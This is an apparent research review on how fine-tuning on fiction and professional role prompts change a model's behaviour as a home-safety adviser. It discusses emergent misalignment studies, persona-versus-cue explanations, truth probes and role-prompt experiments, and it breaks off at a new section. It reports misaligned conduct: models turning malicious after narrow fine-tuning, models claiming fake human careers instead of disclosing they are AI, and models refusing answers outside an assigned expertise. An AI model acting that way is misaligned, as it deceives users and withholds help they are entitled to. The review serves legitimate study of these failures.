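If habits depend on cues, bad behaviour should be most common on questions that resemble the training prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, by Li and colleagues, tests this on models with emergent misalignment. The measure of resemblance comes from the model before its harmful fine-tuning:

d(x) = 1 − cos(a(x), μ)

Here a(x) is the model's activity in one of its middle layers at the last token of a question x, and μ is the average of that activity over the training prompts. The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction, so a small d means the model represents the question much as it represents the training prompts.

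Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. They then asked each model 822 questions from real users, chosen because a harmful answer was possible, and had GPT-5.4 score the answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, where −1 would mean that the score always fell as the distance grew. Before the harmful training, the correlation was close to zero. The distance therefore predicted, before any harmful training, which kinds of question would later get answers with higher evil scores.

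The figure overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the best-performing layer, although many other layers showed the same trend. Zhang and colleagues used a related method on individual questions and found that the model's activity before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmless its answers were afterwards, so resemblance matters a good deal but leaves at least half the variation unexplained.

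The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the advice, and insecure code as ordinary conversation about code, keeping the content the same. Misalignment on conversational test questions was on average 52.5% lower when the training data was in code format. If the model had simply inferred a bad character from the content, the format should have made less difference.

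Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that one bad character explains all these cases. Other researchers had found a direction in models' internal activity that seemed to represent misalignment in general. Li and colleagues extracted such a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. When they instead removed the direction extracted from the medical model itself, the rate fell to 1.3%.

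Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only received a system prompt telling them to be evil. Across four models, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 under the evil prompt. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

The comparison does not fully support that conclusion. The average for the evil prompt covers results ranging from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. A prompt that demands evil in every answer is also a poor substitute for a character learned from one type of conversation, because such a character might well appear most strongly in similar conversations. The results are still evidence against a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere.

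Distance is also a limited explanation. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, its average evil score could vary by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. This is more evidence that small details of a prompt matter, but distance barely predicted which additions would make the answers worse. Li and colleagues predicted this better by fitting a direction in the model's activity to the scores themselves, although the correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75, still left much unexplained.

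### Harmless data and uncertain measurements

Some misalignment after fine-tuning may come from forgetting rather than from a new character or a specific cue. Forgetting can weaken a model's safety training as well as its abilities, and it is easy to mistake for a more specific effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) use it as an example in *Position*, where they argue that researchers studying human-like failures in AI often claim more than their evidence supports.

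To see how large the effect might be, they repeated two earlier experiments on Llama 3.1 8B using harmless data. One dataset had 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in areas such as art and music. The other had 200 correct, practical answers that all involved excrement. On standard test questions, 5.88% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on the first dataset and 4.52% after training on the second. Other researchers had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. The model trained on unpopular tastes was also rather damaged, since nearly a quarter of its 1,200 answers did not count as coherent.

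Gupta and colleagues caution that these results do not distinguish between lost safety training, lost ability, a changed persona and other explanations. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with data written by people. Training on the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum produced some broad misalignment, although training on the most downvoted answers produced more.

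If a model fine-tuned on horror stories and later used as an adviser gave harmful answers 5% of the time, that rate alone would be little evidence that the horror was the cause, because a model trained on odd but cheerful stories might do the same. Testing this would require a second model trained on an equally unusual dataset without the horror.

The measurements also depend heavily on the judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes, using GPT-5 mini instead of GPT-4o mini, the misalignment rate rose from 3.72% to 8.02%. Counting answers that scored exactly 30 for alignment, the usual cut-off, could change the rate by several more points. Small differences between published rates are therefore weak evidence for either view.

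### What would set off a horror habit

The cue view predicts that the horror-trained adviser, under the same prompt, will be more likely to answer with dread when a tenant writes that the boiler has started rumbling at night than when a tenant asks what pressure the gauge should show. Unlike the second message, the first happens to resemble the opening of a horror story, with a house, darkness and an unexplained sound.

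The Tülu 3 case complicates this, because its questions were nothing like the opening of a story. The cue was the kind of prompt that had come before stories in the training data. The cue for a horror habit should therefore vary with how the developer prepared the fiction. The likely cues in the table are inferred from this reasoning, not from experiments.

| Fiction data | What precedes the fiction in training | What might set off the habit in an adviser |
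|---|---|---|
| Raw novels | Earlier narrative prose | A long message that recounts events like a story |
| Stories written on request | A request for a scene | A request to describe what could happen if the boiler is ignored |
| Stories given in answer to practical questions | A short practical question | Almost any question from a tenant |
| In-character chat | A description of a character | The adviser prompt, if it reads like a character description |

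The view also predicts that fine-tuning will have little effect when no cue is present. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) casts some doubt on this. The paper examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, and compared their internal activity before and after training on the first few tokens of random web pages. The differences contained clear signs of the training topic even on this unrelated text. Amplifying them while a model answered unrelated requests made its answers more like the training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced text about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

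So a topic still influences the model when its cue is missing. But the researchers had to amplify the difference to get such obvious effects, and a faint trace in a model's activity may never change an answer. They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting that arises when every training example shares a theme, and they found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. A dataset made up entirely of horror has this weakness, and ConicCat's mixed training data should have less of it.

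### The case for personas against cues

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation of the same arithmetic failure in Claude Haiku based on character. In their view, the model has conflicting evidence about the Assistant, so it behaves like an actor following inconsistent stage directions. It represents the Assistant as knowledgeable, but also as someone who says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about sums, perhaps because these look like trick questions. This is possible, but the same kind of explanation could be fitted to nearly any odd habit after the fact, and it doesn't explain why "Is" and "Can" get different answers.

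People who attribute these effects to a change in the model's character have a stronger argument when a model does something its training data never demonstrated. Tülu 3's stories, refusals and stock phrases were all in its data, so a learned link between cue and response is enough to explain them. But Betley and colleagues' model talked about enslaving humans, and the insecure code it was trained on contained no such remarks. A question's similarity to the training data helps predict whether it will get a bad answer, but doesn't explain why training on code would lead to talk of enslaving humans. A malicious character would explain the connection, since it could produce both.

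Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. It had learned a fact about a character and acted on it, which is hard to describe as repeating a habit. Vetter and colleagues provide direct evidence from inside models. They strengthened single persona-related features in previously well-behaved models and induced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

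In the security-course control, users had asked for the insecure code, and the trained model was largely harmless. Marks and colleagues take this to mean that the model's character didn't change. A forum post, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, offers another explanation. When every training prompt contains the same kind of request, that request can become a cue. The model may have learned the bad behaviour but tied it to the request, so that ordinary test questions don't trigger it.

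Both accounts predict good answers to ordinary questions, but only the cue account predicts problems with questions that resemble the training prompts. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on a horror dataset in which every prompt asks for horror, and is then used to advise tenants. A developer could test it on a hundred routine questions, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether a tenant's description of noises at night would lead it to write horror.

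Some recent work combines the two views. Zhao and colleagues found that a trained behaviour spread less widely the further the training prompt was from the model's default persona, which puts the effect of distance in persona terms. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats a persona as something that a model can learn by accident alongside the intended task, because the way developers put a dataset together determines both. It describes a model's answers as a mixture over personas, which one can write as

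p(y | x) = Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s | x) p(y | x, s)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and s a persona. Fine-tuning can change p(s | x), the probability that a given persona answers a given prompt, and it can do so for some prompts much more than for others. In a horror-trained adviser, for instance, a narrator who expects the worst might answer 30% of questions about noises at night and 1% of questions about pressure gauges. The narrator would be a character in the sense that Marks and colleagues have in mind, and the noise would be its cue.

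## The view that role-play is a performance a new role can replace

In the third view, the horror narrator is a part the model can play. Training on fiction makes the model better at the part, and perhaps quicker to take it up, but does not change what it has learned about boilers, gas and carbon monoxide. A system prompt for a home-safety adviser then gives the model a different part, which it plays using the same knowledge.

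### The role-play account of dialogue models

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave an early version of this account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as a language model continuing a script. The text before the conversation describes a character, and the model writes what such a character would plausibly reply. They call this "role-play all the way down" because, in their view, the helpful assistant is also one of these characters and the model has no truer voice of its own.

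On this view, the model is like an improviser because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. If a user asks a model to think of an object for a game of twenty questions, it doesn't choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that also fits. Similarly, many characters are possible at the start of a conversation, and each new line narrows the range. A prompt that describes a safety adviser should rule out most horror narrators before the user types anything.

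The account also explains how a model can write something false while still having the correct information. It may be making things up, repeating an error stored in its weights, or playing a character who deceives. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that regenerating the reply helps tell these cases apart, since invented answers vary a lot while stored errors stay much the same. A deceptive character's answers may also stay the same within one context but are likely to change in another.

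However, their paper is about base models. They say it is unclear how well the metaphor holds after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, when the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. A horror fine-tune also changes the weights, so we can't conclude from their account alone that the narrator is still one role among many.

### Knowledge that shows through a role

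A role does not replace a model's knowledge, since models playing a medieval character often answer questions about smartphones. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. They asked whether the character knew of something from a later period or another fictional world, and separately asked a multiple-choice question about the same thing, with an option to decline. GPT-4o correctly said the character didn't know 91.3% of the time, but declined the multiple-choice question only 18.9% of the time. The newer GPT-5.5 declined 45.2% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 64.4%.

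Some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses. To check, Han and colleagues repeated the cases about people and characters from outside the role's world, this time with the model playing the person in question. GPT-5.5 had the relevant knowledge in 510 of 519 cases, so the original character's ignorance was a performance, and the model often performed it poorly.

Some models are much better than others at playing a character who lacks information the model has. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote scenes such as one in which a character who knows no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish where they have hidden a mirror. Across 11 open models, characters used such speech 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. Five of six proprietary models rarely did so. When the character could understand or hear the speech,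 those five used it in about 99% of replies, so the information was still available to them. Two open models had also mostly avoided using speech the character couldn't follow, but changing only the scene's layout or the character's description raised their use of unheard speech from under 10 points to over 60.

Both studies assigned the roles through prompts. The hidden facts in Zhang's scenes were also in the prompt, whereas an adviser model's knowledge of boilers is in its weights. The studies show that a model can play a character without losing knowledge, but not what happens when developers fine-tune it to play that character.

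### Testing whether a model believes its role

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 statements now known to be false that the persona would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". They also wrote 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

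They induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt pointed to the person without naming them.
- Supervised fine-tuning with LoRA used 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer recipe, trained the model towards a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then on self-descriptions in that character.

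For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment in models by training them on bad medical advice.

"Belief" here is shorthand for two measurements. One comes from a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is true. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted theirs to 800 true and 800 false statements. For a statement s, the probe computes

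r(s) = w · a(s) + b

where a(s) is the model's activity at the statement's last token, and w and b are numbers chosen to separate the true examples from the false ones. Raw scores aren't comparable between models, so the researchers rescaled them:

z(s) = (r(s) − m<sub>false</sub>) / (m<sub>true</sub> − m<sub>false</sub>)

Here m<sub>false</sub> and m<sub>true</sub> are the average scores of known false and true statements, so on this scale a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. The "lift" is how far a set of false statements moves up this scale after training. Because fine-tuning can change how a model represents truth, a new probe was fitted to each fine-tuned model.

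The other measurement is behavioural and adapts tests from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote the false claim into the conversation as the model's own first answer, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the reply defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it.

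### Results for shallow and deep training

The main results for Llama 3.3 70B are as follows.

| Training | Movement towards "true" | Claim defended when challenged | Later answer consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 300 answers certainly taught the model its part. When asked about its name, birthplace and period, it answered as the persona 98.4% of the time. Yet the persona's false beliefs hardly moved on the probe's scale. They ended at 0.43, while statements that are true today and that the persona would also have accepted scored 0.86. (They had started well above 0, presumably because outdated science sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood.)

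The model also gave up those false beliefs easily. It defended them 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements from the persona's period. The best evidence for the view is that the model often withdrew a claim and stayed in character within a single reply. For example, a model speaking as Darwin could give up belief in the aether and still sound like a Victorian naturalist. However, about a third of the later answers still fitted the false belief.

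Open Character Training had a deeper effect. Besides defending the persona's false beliefs, the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This would be a serious fault in an adviser. A model trained this thoroughly as a Victorian physician might reject current medicine, not just describe it in old-fashioned language.

The table includes two kinds of probe figures. The +0.05 and +0.28 are direct lifts, whereas the +0.124 is the shift in the persona's beliefs minus the shift in falsehoods the persona would have rejected. On this relative measure, in a later layer of the model, Open Character Training reached +0.201 and the 300 answers were close to zero, so the ordering holds. The size of Open Character Training's effect is less certain, because the +0.201 fell to about +0.04 when Sturgeon and colleagues used the original model's probe instead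 of a new one, but rose to +0.39 when they kept that probe's direction and only recalibrated the scale.

The 56% for emergent misalignment covers 13 types of statement, from denial of historical atrocities to ordinary errors of geography, while the lift of +0.28 covers only the statements about atrocities and the people responsible for them. The misaligned models defended false claims of every type at high rates, which suggests a general tendency not to back down as well as a changed outlook. The 62.3% and 56% therefore do not show that character training instils beliefs more firmly than emergent misalignment does.

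### What a truth probe may be measuring

A probe finds a pattern that separates true from false statements in its training examples. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could also reflect how coherent or likely a statement is. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that surrounding text often changed probe readings even when it should have been irrelevant to the statement's truth.

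Roles can also change the readings. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B a script in which two AI models argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's reading of statements about consciousness shifted back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. In another conversation, the model played a spiritual guide who believed in chakras. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction changed the readings much less.

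Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swings as role-play, not as changes in underlying belief. This supports the view that roles are replaceable, since the readings reversed when the role did. But it also weakens any argument based on a probe alone, because a reading of "true" may mean only that a statement suits the current role. Sturgeon and colleagues' behavioural tests therefore provide a valuable second source of evidence, though they agreed only loosely with the probe on individual statements. Defence rates rose from roughly 7% for statements with low probe scores to 27% for those with high ones.

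### From Darwin to a horror narrator

Sturgeon and colleagues tested their fine-tuned personas with the persona's system prompt still in place. They never told the Darwin model to act as a doctor, so they did not directly test whether a new role can replace an old one. The persona prompt should bring out the persona's beliefs as strongly as anything could, so if those beliefs were weak even then, they should be weaker under an adviser prompt that doesn't mention Darwin. This inference applies much less to manner, which was strong under the persona prompt and might persist without it.

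Horror narrators also differ from historical figures such as Darwin, who held definite beliefs that researchers can list and check. A horror narrator mostly has expectations, for instance that the noise has a hidden cause or that help will come too late. An adviser could tell a tenant that the rumbling "may be a fault that no gauge will show" without stating anything false, and neither a truth probe nor a factual quiz would detect the dread. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten fictional characters, including the murderous computer HAL 9000, but only to check that the probe remained stable.

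A model can also keep its knowledge while its judgement changes, as happened when Su and colleagues trained models on an evil character's answers. Likewise, an adviser model trained on horror could pass an exam on gas safety but fail to tell a user when to leave the house.

### Abilities lost in role-play training

Some role-play training does damage abilities that a professional role needs. In *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese developer Kuaishou GameMind Lab reports that fully fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on dialogues with characters from a novel and its world lowered the model's overall score on a software tool-use test from 24.83 to 12.53. The model could still make a simple call to one tool, but its score for making several calls at once fell from 93 to 0.5. It also mostly stopped recognising when no tool was suitable. An adviser that used tools this poorly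 might fail to look up a boiler's service record, even if it knew its subject well.

The lab avoided most of the loss by training a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the role-play model's output. The new model played the characters about as well and scored 24.78 on the tool test, so the damage came from the training method, and a model can learn to play characters without most of it. Mixing in ordinary data may also help. In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) report no loss of general reasoning after role-play training in which half of the 80,000 supervised examples were general instructions.

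Kuaishou's lab also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the model readily learned the format of the dialogues and how to follow a character's profile, but very little about the novel's world. Full fine-tuning raised the score for knowledge of that world from 1.9 to 38.1. Sturgeon and colleagues used LoRA for their 300 answers, which may partly explain why beliefs moved so little. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also used LoRA to produce emergent misalignment, which moved the probe much further.

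### Voice before facts

If this view is right, carry-over will affect an adviser's voice more than its facts. After fine-tuning on horror, the adviser might call the boiler's rumble a growl, but it should still name limescale as a likely cause and warn the tenant not to open a gas boiler. If it does give dangerous advice, a clearer description of its role should usually correct it, because the right answer is still in the weights. Until then, the tenant is in as much danger as if the right answer had been lost. Shanahan and colleagues similarly note that a user whom a chatbot tricks into sending money would find little consolation in learning that it was only playing a role.

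The exception is training that alters the character itself, which doesn't seem to depend on the number of examples. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a model on 7,049 answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, to match the amount of bad medical advice they had used to train a misaligned model. The Lovelace model defended her false beliefs 3.3% of the time, while the misaligned model defended its own false claims 45.8% of the time. They tested only one persona, but the result suggests that a developer could train a model on thousands of in-character horror replies and it would still drop the narrator's beliefs when challenged. Training the model to describe itself as the narrator, as Open Character Training does, would be riskier.

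## How much a professional role prompt changes advice

A home-safety prompt can keep horror out of a model's advice only if the prompt has a strong effect. Researchers have measured that effect in models with no fiction training by asking the same questions with and without a professional role. Much depends on the task, and researchers disagree about how much such prompts achieve. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about whether these instructions reliably control a model's behaviour.

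### Exam questions

Giving a model a role changes its accuracy on multiple-choice questions very little. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Across four families of open models, no role did significantly better than having no role, and some did slightly worse. Picking the best role for each question would have raised accuracy considerably, but the methods they tried for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random.

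*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for six OpenAI and Google models, each asked 198 doctoral-level science questions 25 times. Giving the models the role of a world-class expert in the subject did not reliably improve their answers. On a second test, expert roles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash a little but did not help its successor. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in a different subject, it refused to answer in about 11 of the 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. A model given the role of a boiler engineer might similarly refuse to answer a question about a smoking socket.

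*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found clearer harm. Accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short role description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when the prompt gave it the role of a mathematics expert. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role pushes the model towards following instructions, which interferes with recalling facts.

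But longer descriptions had benefits too. A detailed "safety monitor" role raised the share of manipulative requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from a minimal version. Both the benefit and the drawback were larger in models with more training in obeying system prompts. A housing company that writes a long, careful adviser prompt may therefore get an adviser that behaves better but is slightly less knowledgeable.

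### Names, colours and other irrelevant details

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, first set out what a role ought to do, then tested whether it does. They proposed three tests:

- **Expertise:** an expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no role.
- **Robustness:** details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name or a favourite colour, should make no difference.
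- **Fidelity:** relevant details should have the expected effect, so a role with a degree should outscore one with only primary schooling.

The first two tests use the same quantity:

A(p) = M(p) − M(∅)

Here M(p) is the model's accuracy under role p, and ∅ means no role. For an expert, A should be zero or higher. The robustness score is the lowest A among a set of irrelevant roles, and should be zero. To measure fidelity, the researchers ranked roles by how accurate each should make the model, then calculated how closely the actual ranking matched.

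The study tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles passed the expertise test on 78% to 100% of tasks, although a pass often meant only that the role made no significant difference. The models did much worse on robustness to irrelevant details. Adding a sentence such as "Your favorite color is green" could lower accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Depending on the model and the detail, irrelevant details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, usually for the worse. These results use the worst of twelve names or six colours, so a typical name does much less damage. Even so, names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

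Relevant details had surprisingly small effects. Each step up in education added 0.7 points on average, each step in specialisation 0.8, and each step closer to the subject of the question 0.2.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried to fix the robustness problem by telling models to ignore irrelevant details, or by having them answer without a role and then revise the answer in role. This helped the two models with about 70 billion weights but made the smaller ones worse. The fiction models described earlier have between 8 and 27 billion weights, so these remedies may not suit them. A company that names its adviser Sam and gives it a friendly backstory could also change its accuracy by accident. If a tester then compared that adviser with the original model under a plainer prompt, some of the difference could come from the name rather than from fine-tuning on horror.

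### An emergency physician and routine patients

Advice also involves judging how serious a problem is. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five medical models (four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 and Google's MedGemma 27B). Each model ran with no role and with one-sentence system prompts that made it an emergency department physician, an emergency department nurse or a helpful assistant. The models had to decide whether each patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. Of the patients, 1,466 had come to an emergency department with a suspected stroke or a brief stroke-like attack. Another 201 cases described generally less urgent symptoms.

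On the emergency cases, the medical roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and the models' probabilities better predicted whether their answers were right. On the routine cases, the same roles lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made the probabilities less reliable. Some smaller models also became about 20 points less likely to write the answer they had scored as most probable. Abdullahi and colleagues describe the losses as comparable to the gains, though the loss in accuracy was about half the gain.

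The medical roles also made the models more likely to choose emergency care, by up to 21 percentage points. That change could produce much of this pattern without any improvement in judgement. In an invented example with only two options, suppose 90% of patients in one group need emergency care and 10% in another do. A model recommends emergency care for 60% of each group at random, and a role raises this to 80%, still at random. Its accuracy rises from 58% to 74% in the first group and falls from 42% to 26% in the second.

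A home-safety role prompt might make a model quicker to tell tenants with boiler problems to leave the house. This would help a tenant with a gas leak but needlessly alarm one whose boiler only has limescale. If the model had been fine-tuned on horror fiction, the needless warning would look like an effect of that training, even if the original model gave the same warning under the same prompt.

Describing the adviser's manner may not solve this either. Abdullahi and colleagues also tested bold and cautious versions of the emergency physician. In the largest HuatuoGPT model, the cautious physician chose emergency care for 72% of cases and the bold one for 69%. In MedGemma, the cautious physician chose it for 85% and the bold one for 87%. Telling an adviser to be calm could have equally unpredictable effects.

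The researchers also gave the models 466 patient questions that could tempt a model into unsafe advice. Three AI judges, two of which were also being tested, generally preferred the answers from medical roles. Three clinicians, all co-authors, then compared pairs of answers without knowing which came from a medical role. In the safety comparisons where they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role's answer 77.5% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this was measured on only 16 responses. When they judged the quality of reasoning in the triage cases, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses. The researchers had chosen only cases on which all three AI judges agreed, where the differences should have been relatively easy to see, so even doctors may struggle to tell whether a role has improved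 a model's reasoning.

### Open-ended advice

Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a model explains or plans, which is what most people want from an adviser. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had a judge model score the answers out of five. A well-matched expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, and the overall average went from 4.39 to 4.38. With the role, answers were slightly better on requests for advice and slightly worse on requests for explanation. The role helped in medicine and psychology but not in law or finance, so a lawyer prompt may improve a model's answers less than a doctor prompt.

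In a more detailed comparison, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and a task. They wrote two versions of each request, identical except that only one included the role. Both versions had the same extra rules that software could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A simulated user kept each conversation going for up to five turns, and a judge model marked the answers against a checklist based on the version without the role.

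The table shows, in percentage points, how the role changed the results for five of the eight models. A negative figure for avoiding unsupported specifics means the model made more claims, such as statistics or citations, that nothing in the conversation supported.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following every rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
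| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

The gain in depth can be useful. One user wanted a program to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model's answer covered a generic prediction method. When the request added "as a data scientist", the answer also included a warning that the large volumes of fluid usually given for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. Across the Qwen models, about a third of the gains in depth and procedure remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for answer length, so length alone does not explain the judge's higher scores.

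The role's effect on correctness is much less clear. Ji and colleagues had four judge models from different developers score the same 200 pairs of answers. All four scored the answers given with the role higher for depth and quality of procedures, but two scored them slightly higher for correct domain knowledge and two scored them slightly lower.

All eight models followed rules less often when given a role, and the loss was large. Gemini 3 Flash followed every rule in 89% of cases without a role and 60% with one. For example, a user asked for a search pattern to find mentions of salary in German text, and banned commas from the response. With no role, the model wrote only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an explanation containing four commas. Response length explained almost none of the loss. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of an answer, which is worrying for a company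 that requires its adviser to include a gas warning.

However, these roles and rules were in the user's message. Hu and colleagues found that in models with strong training on system prompts, a role helped more and harmed less when it was in the system prompt. The loss could therefore be smaller for an adviser whose role and rules are both in the system prompt.

### What an adviser prompt can be expected to supply

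Giving a professional role to a model without fiction training fairly reliably changes how its answers look. They include the profession's vocabulary and concerns, and are usually longer and more organised. If a model has been fine-tuned on horror fiction, the role should help reduce the most obvious carry-over, such as a paragraph about something growing in the walls, because a prompt that asks for clear steps and an engineer's vocabulary leaves less room for such material.

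A role prompt is less reliable at giving a model the profession's outlook. Ji and colleagues scored how well each answer reflected the perspective and values of its role, and the averages ranged from 47 to 80 out of 100. Scores for suitable tone were higher, from 76 to 93, although human annotators agreed with the judge much less about tone. An adviser might therefore sound like an engineer but still treat the noise as a horror writer would, as the sign of a hidden cause that gauges can't detect.

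A professional role does not guarantee better judgement. The emergency physician role improved decisions about patients who mostly looked like emergencies and worsened decisions about the rest. If horror training makes a model more inclined to expect danger, a safety role could strengthen that tendency. Whether a role prompt can overcome a trained trait is a separate question that needs experiments on fine-tuned models.

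Specific instructions may affect the advice more than the role does. Basil and colleagues recommend working on instructions for the task before trying expert roles. For the boiler, that could mean telling the model to name the most likely ordinary cause first and to list the signs that mean the tenant should leave. The losses Ji and colleagues measured are a reason to check that the model still follows such instructions when it also has a role.

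### Invented facts before any fiction training

A professional role can lead a model to make up a personal history even without fine-tuning on fiction. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) gave 16 open models roles such as a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, then asked how they had acquired their knowledge. With no role, or as an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of responses. In the professional roles they did so in 36.2% of responses overall, 24.0% for the neurosurgeon and 60.1% for a financial adviser. Some described years at medical school and thousands of operations. The prompts explicitly assigned human careers, so a plainer adviser prompt would probably lead to fewer made-up histories.

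The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered disclosure to 12.4%.

Ji and colleagues found another kind of invention when a user asked for a long medical case study. The model refused without a role, but as a "medical researcher" it wrote the case study, and in a later turn it added an unsupported journal reference and the signature of a doctor at a named hospital. The largest Qwen model gave unsupported specifics in 7.3% of all its responses in a role, most often statistics or the names of people and institutions. Nobody checked these against outside sources, so some may have been true.

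Suppose the horror-trained adviser tells the tenant, "In twenty years I have heard that sound in a dozen old houses, and it was never just the pipes." The last few words might be carry-over from the horror training, but an ordinary model might also invent the twenty years and the dozen houses when a prompt gives it a career. If the adviser made unsupported claims in 10% of its answers and the original model did so in 7% under the same prompt, fiction training could account for at most 3 percentage points of that 10%.

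The comparison has to use the exact model that the developer fine-tuned, because a similar model from another developer would be a poor substitute. In Diep's experiment, the average disclosure rate in professional roles ranged from 2.8% in one model to 74.2% in another, and models of similar size differed by as much as 57 percentage points.

Ji and colleagues found that the increase in unsupported specifics disappeared once they adjusted for answer length, because longer answers have more room for invented details. Training on novels could easily make a model write more, so an adviser trained on horror novels might invent more facts per answer than the original model, but no more per hundred words.

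## Whether a trained trait survives a change of role

A trait that a model learns in one role can appear in others. The best-documented case in a commercial product is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to training for a single optional personality. The same could happen with a horror-trained adviser, because it was trained in one role and the tenant meets it in another.

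### Goblins in ChatGPT

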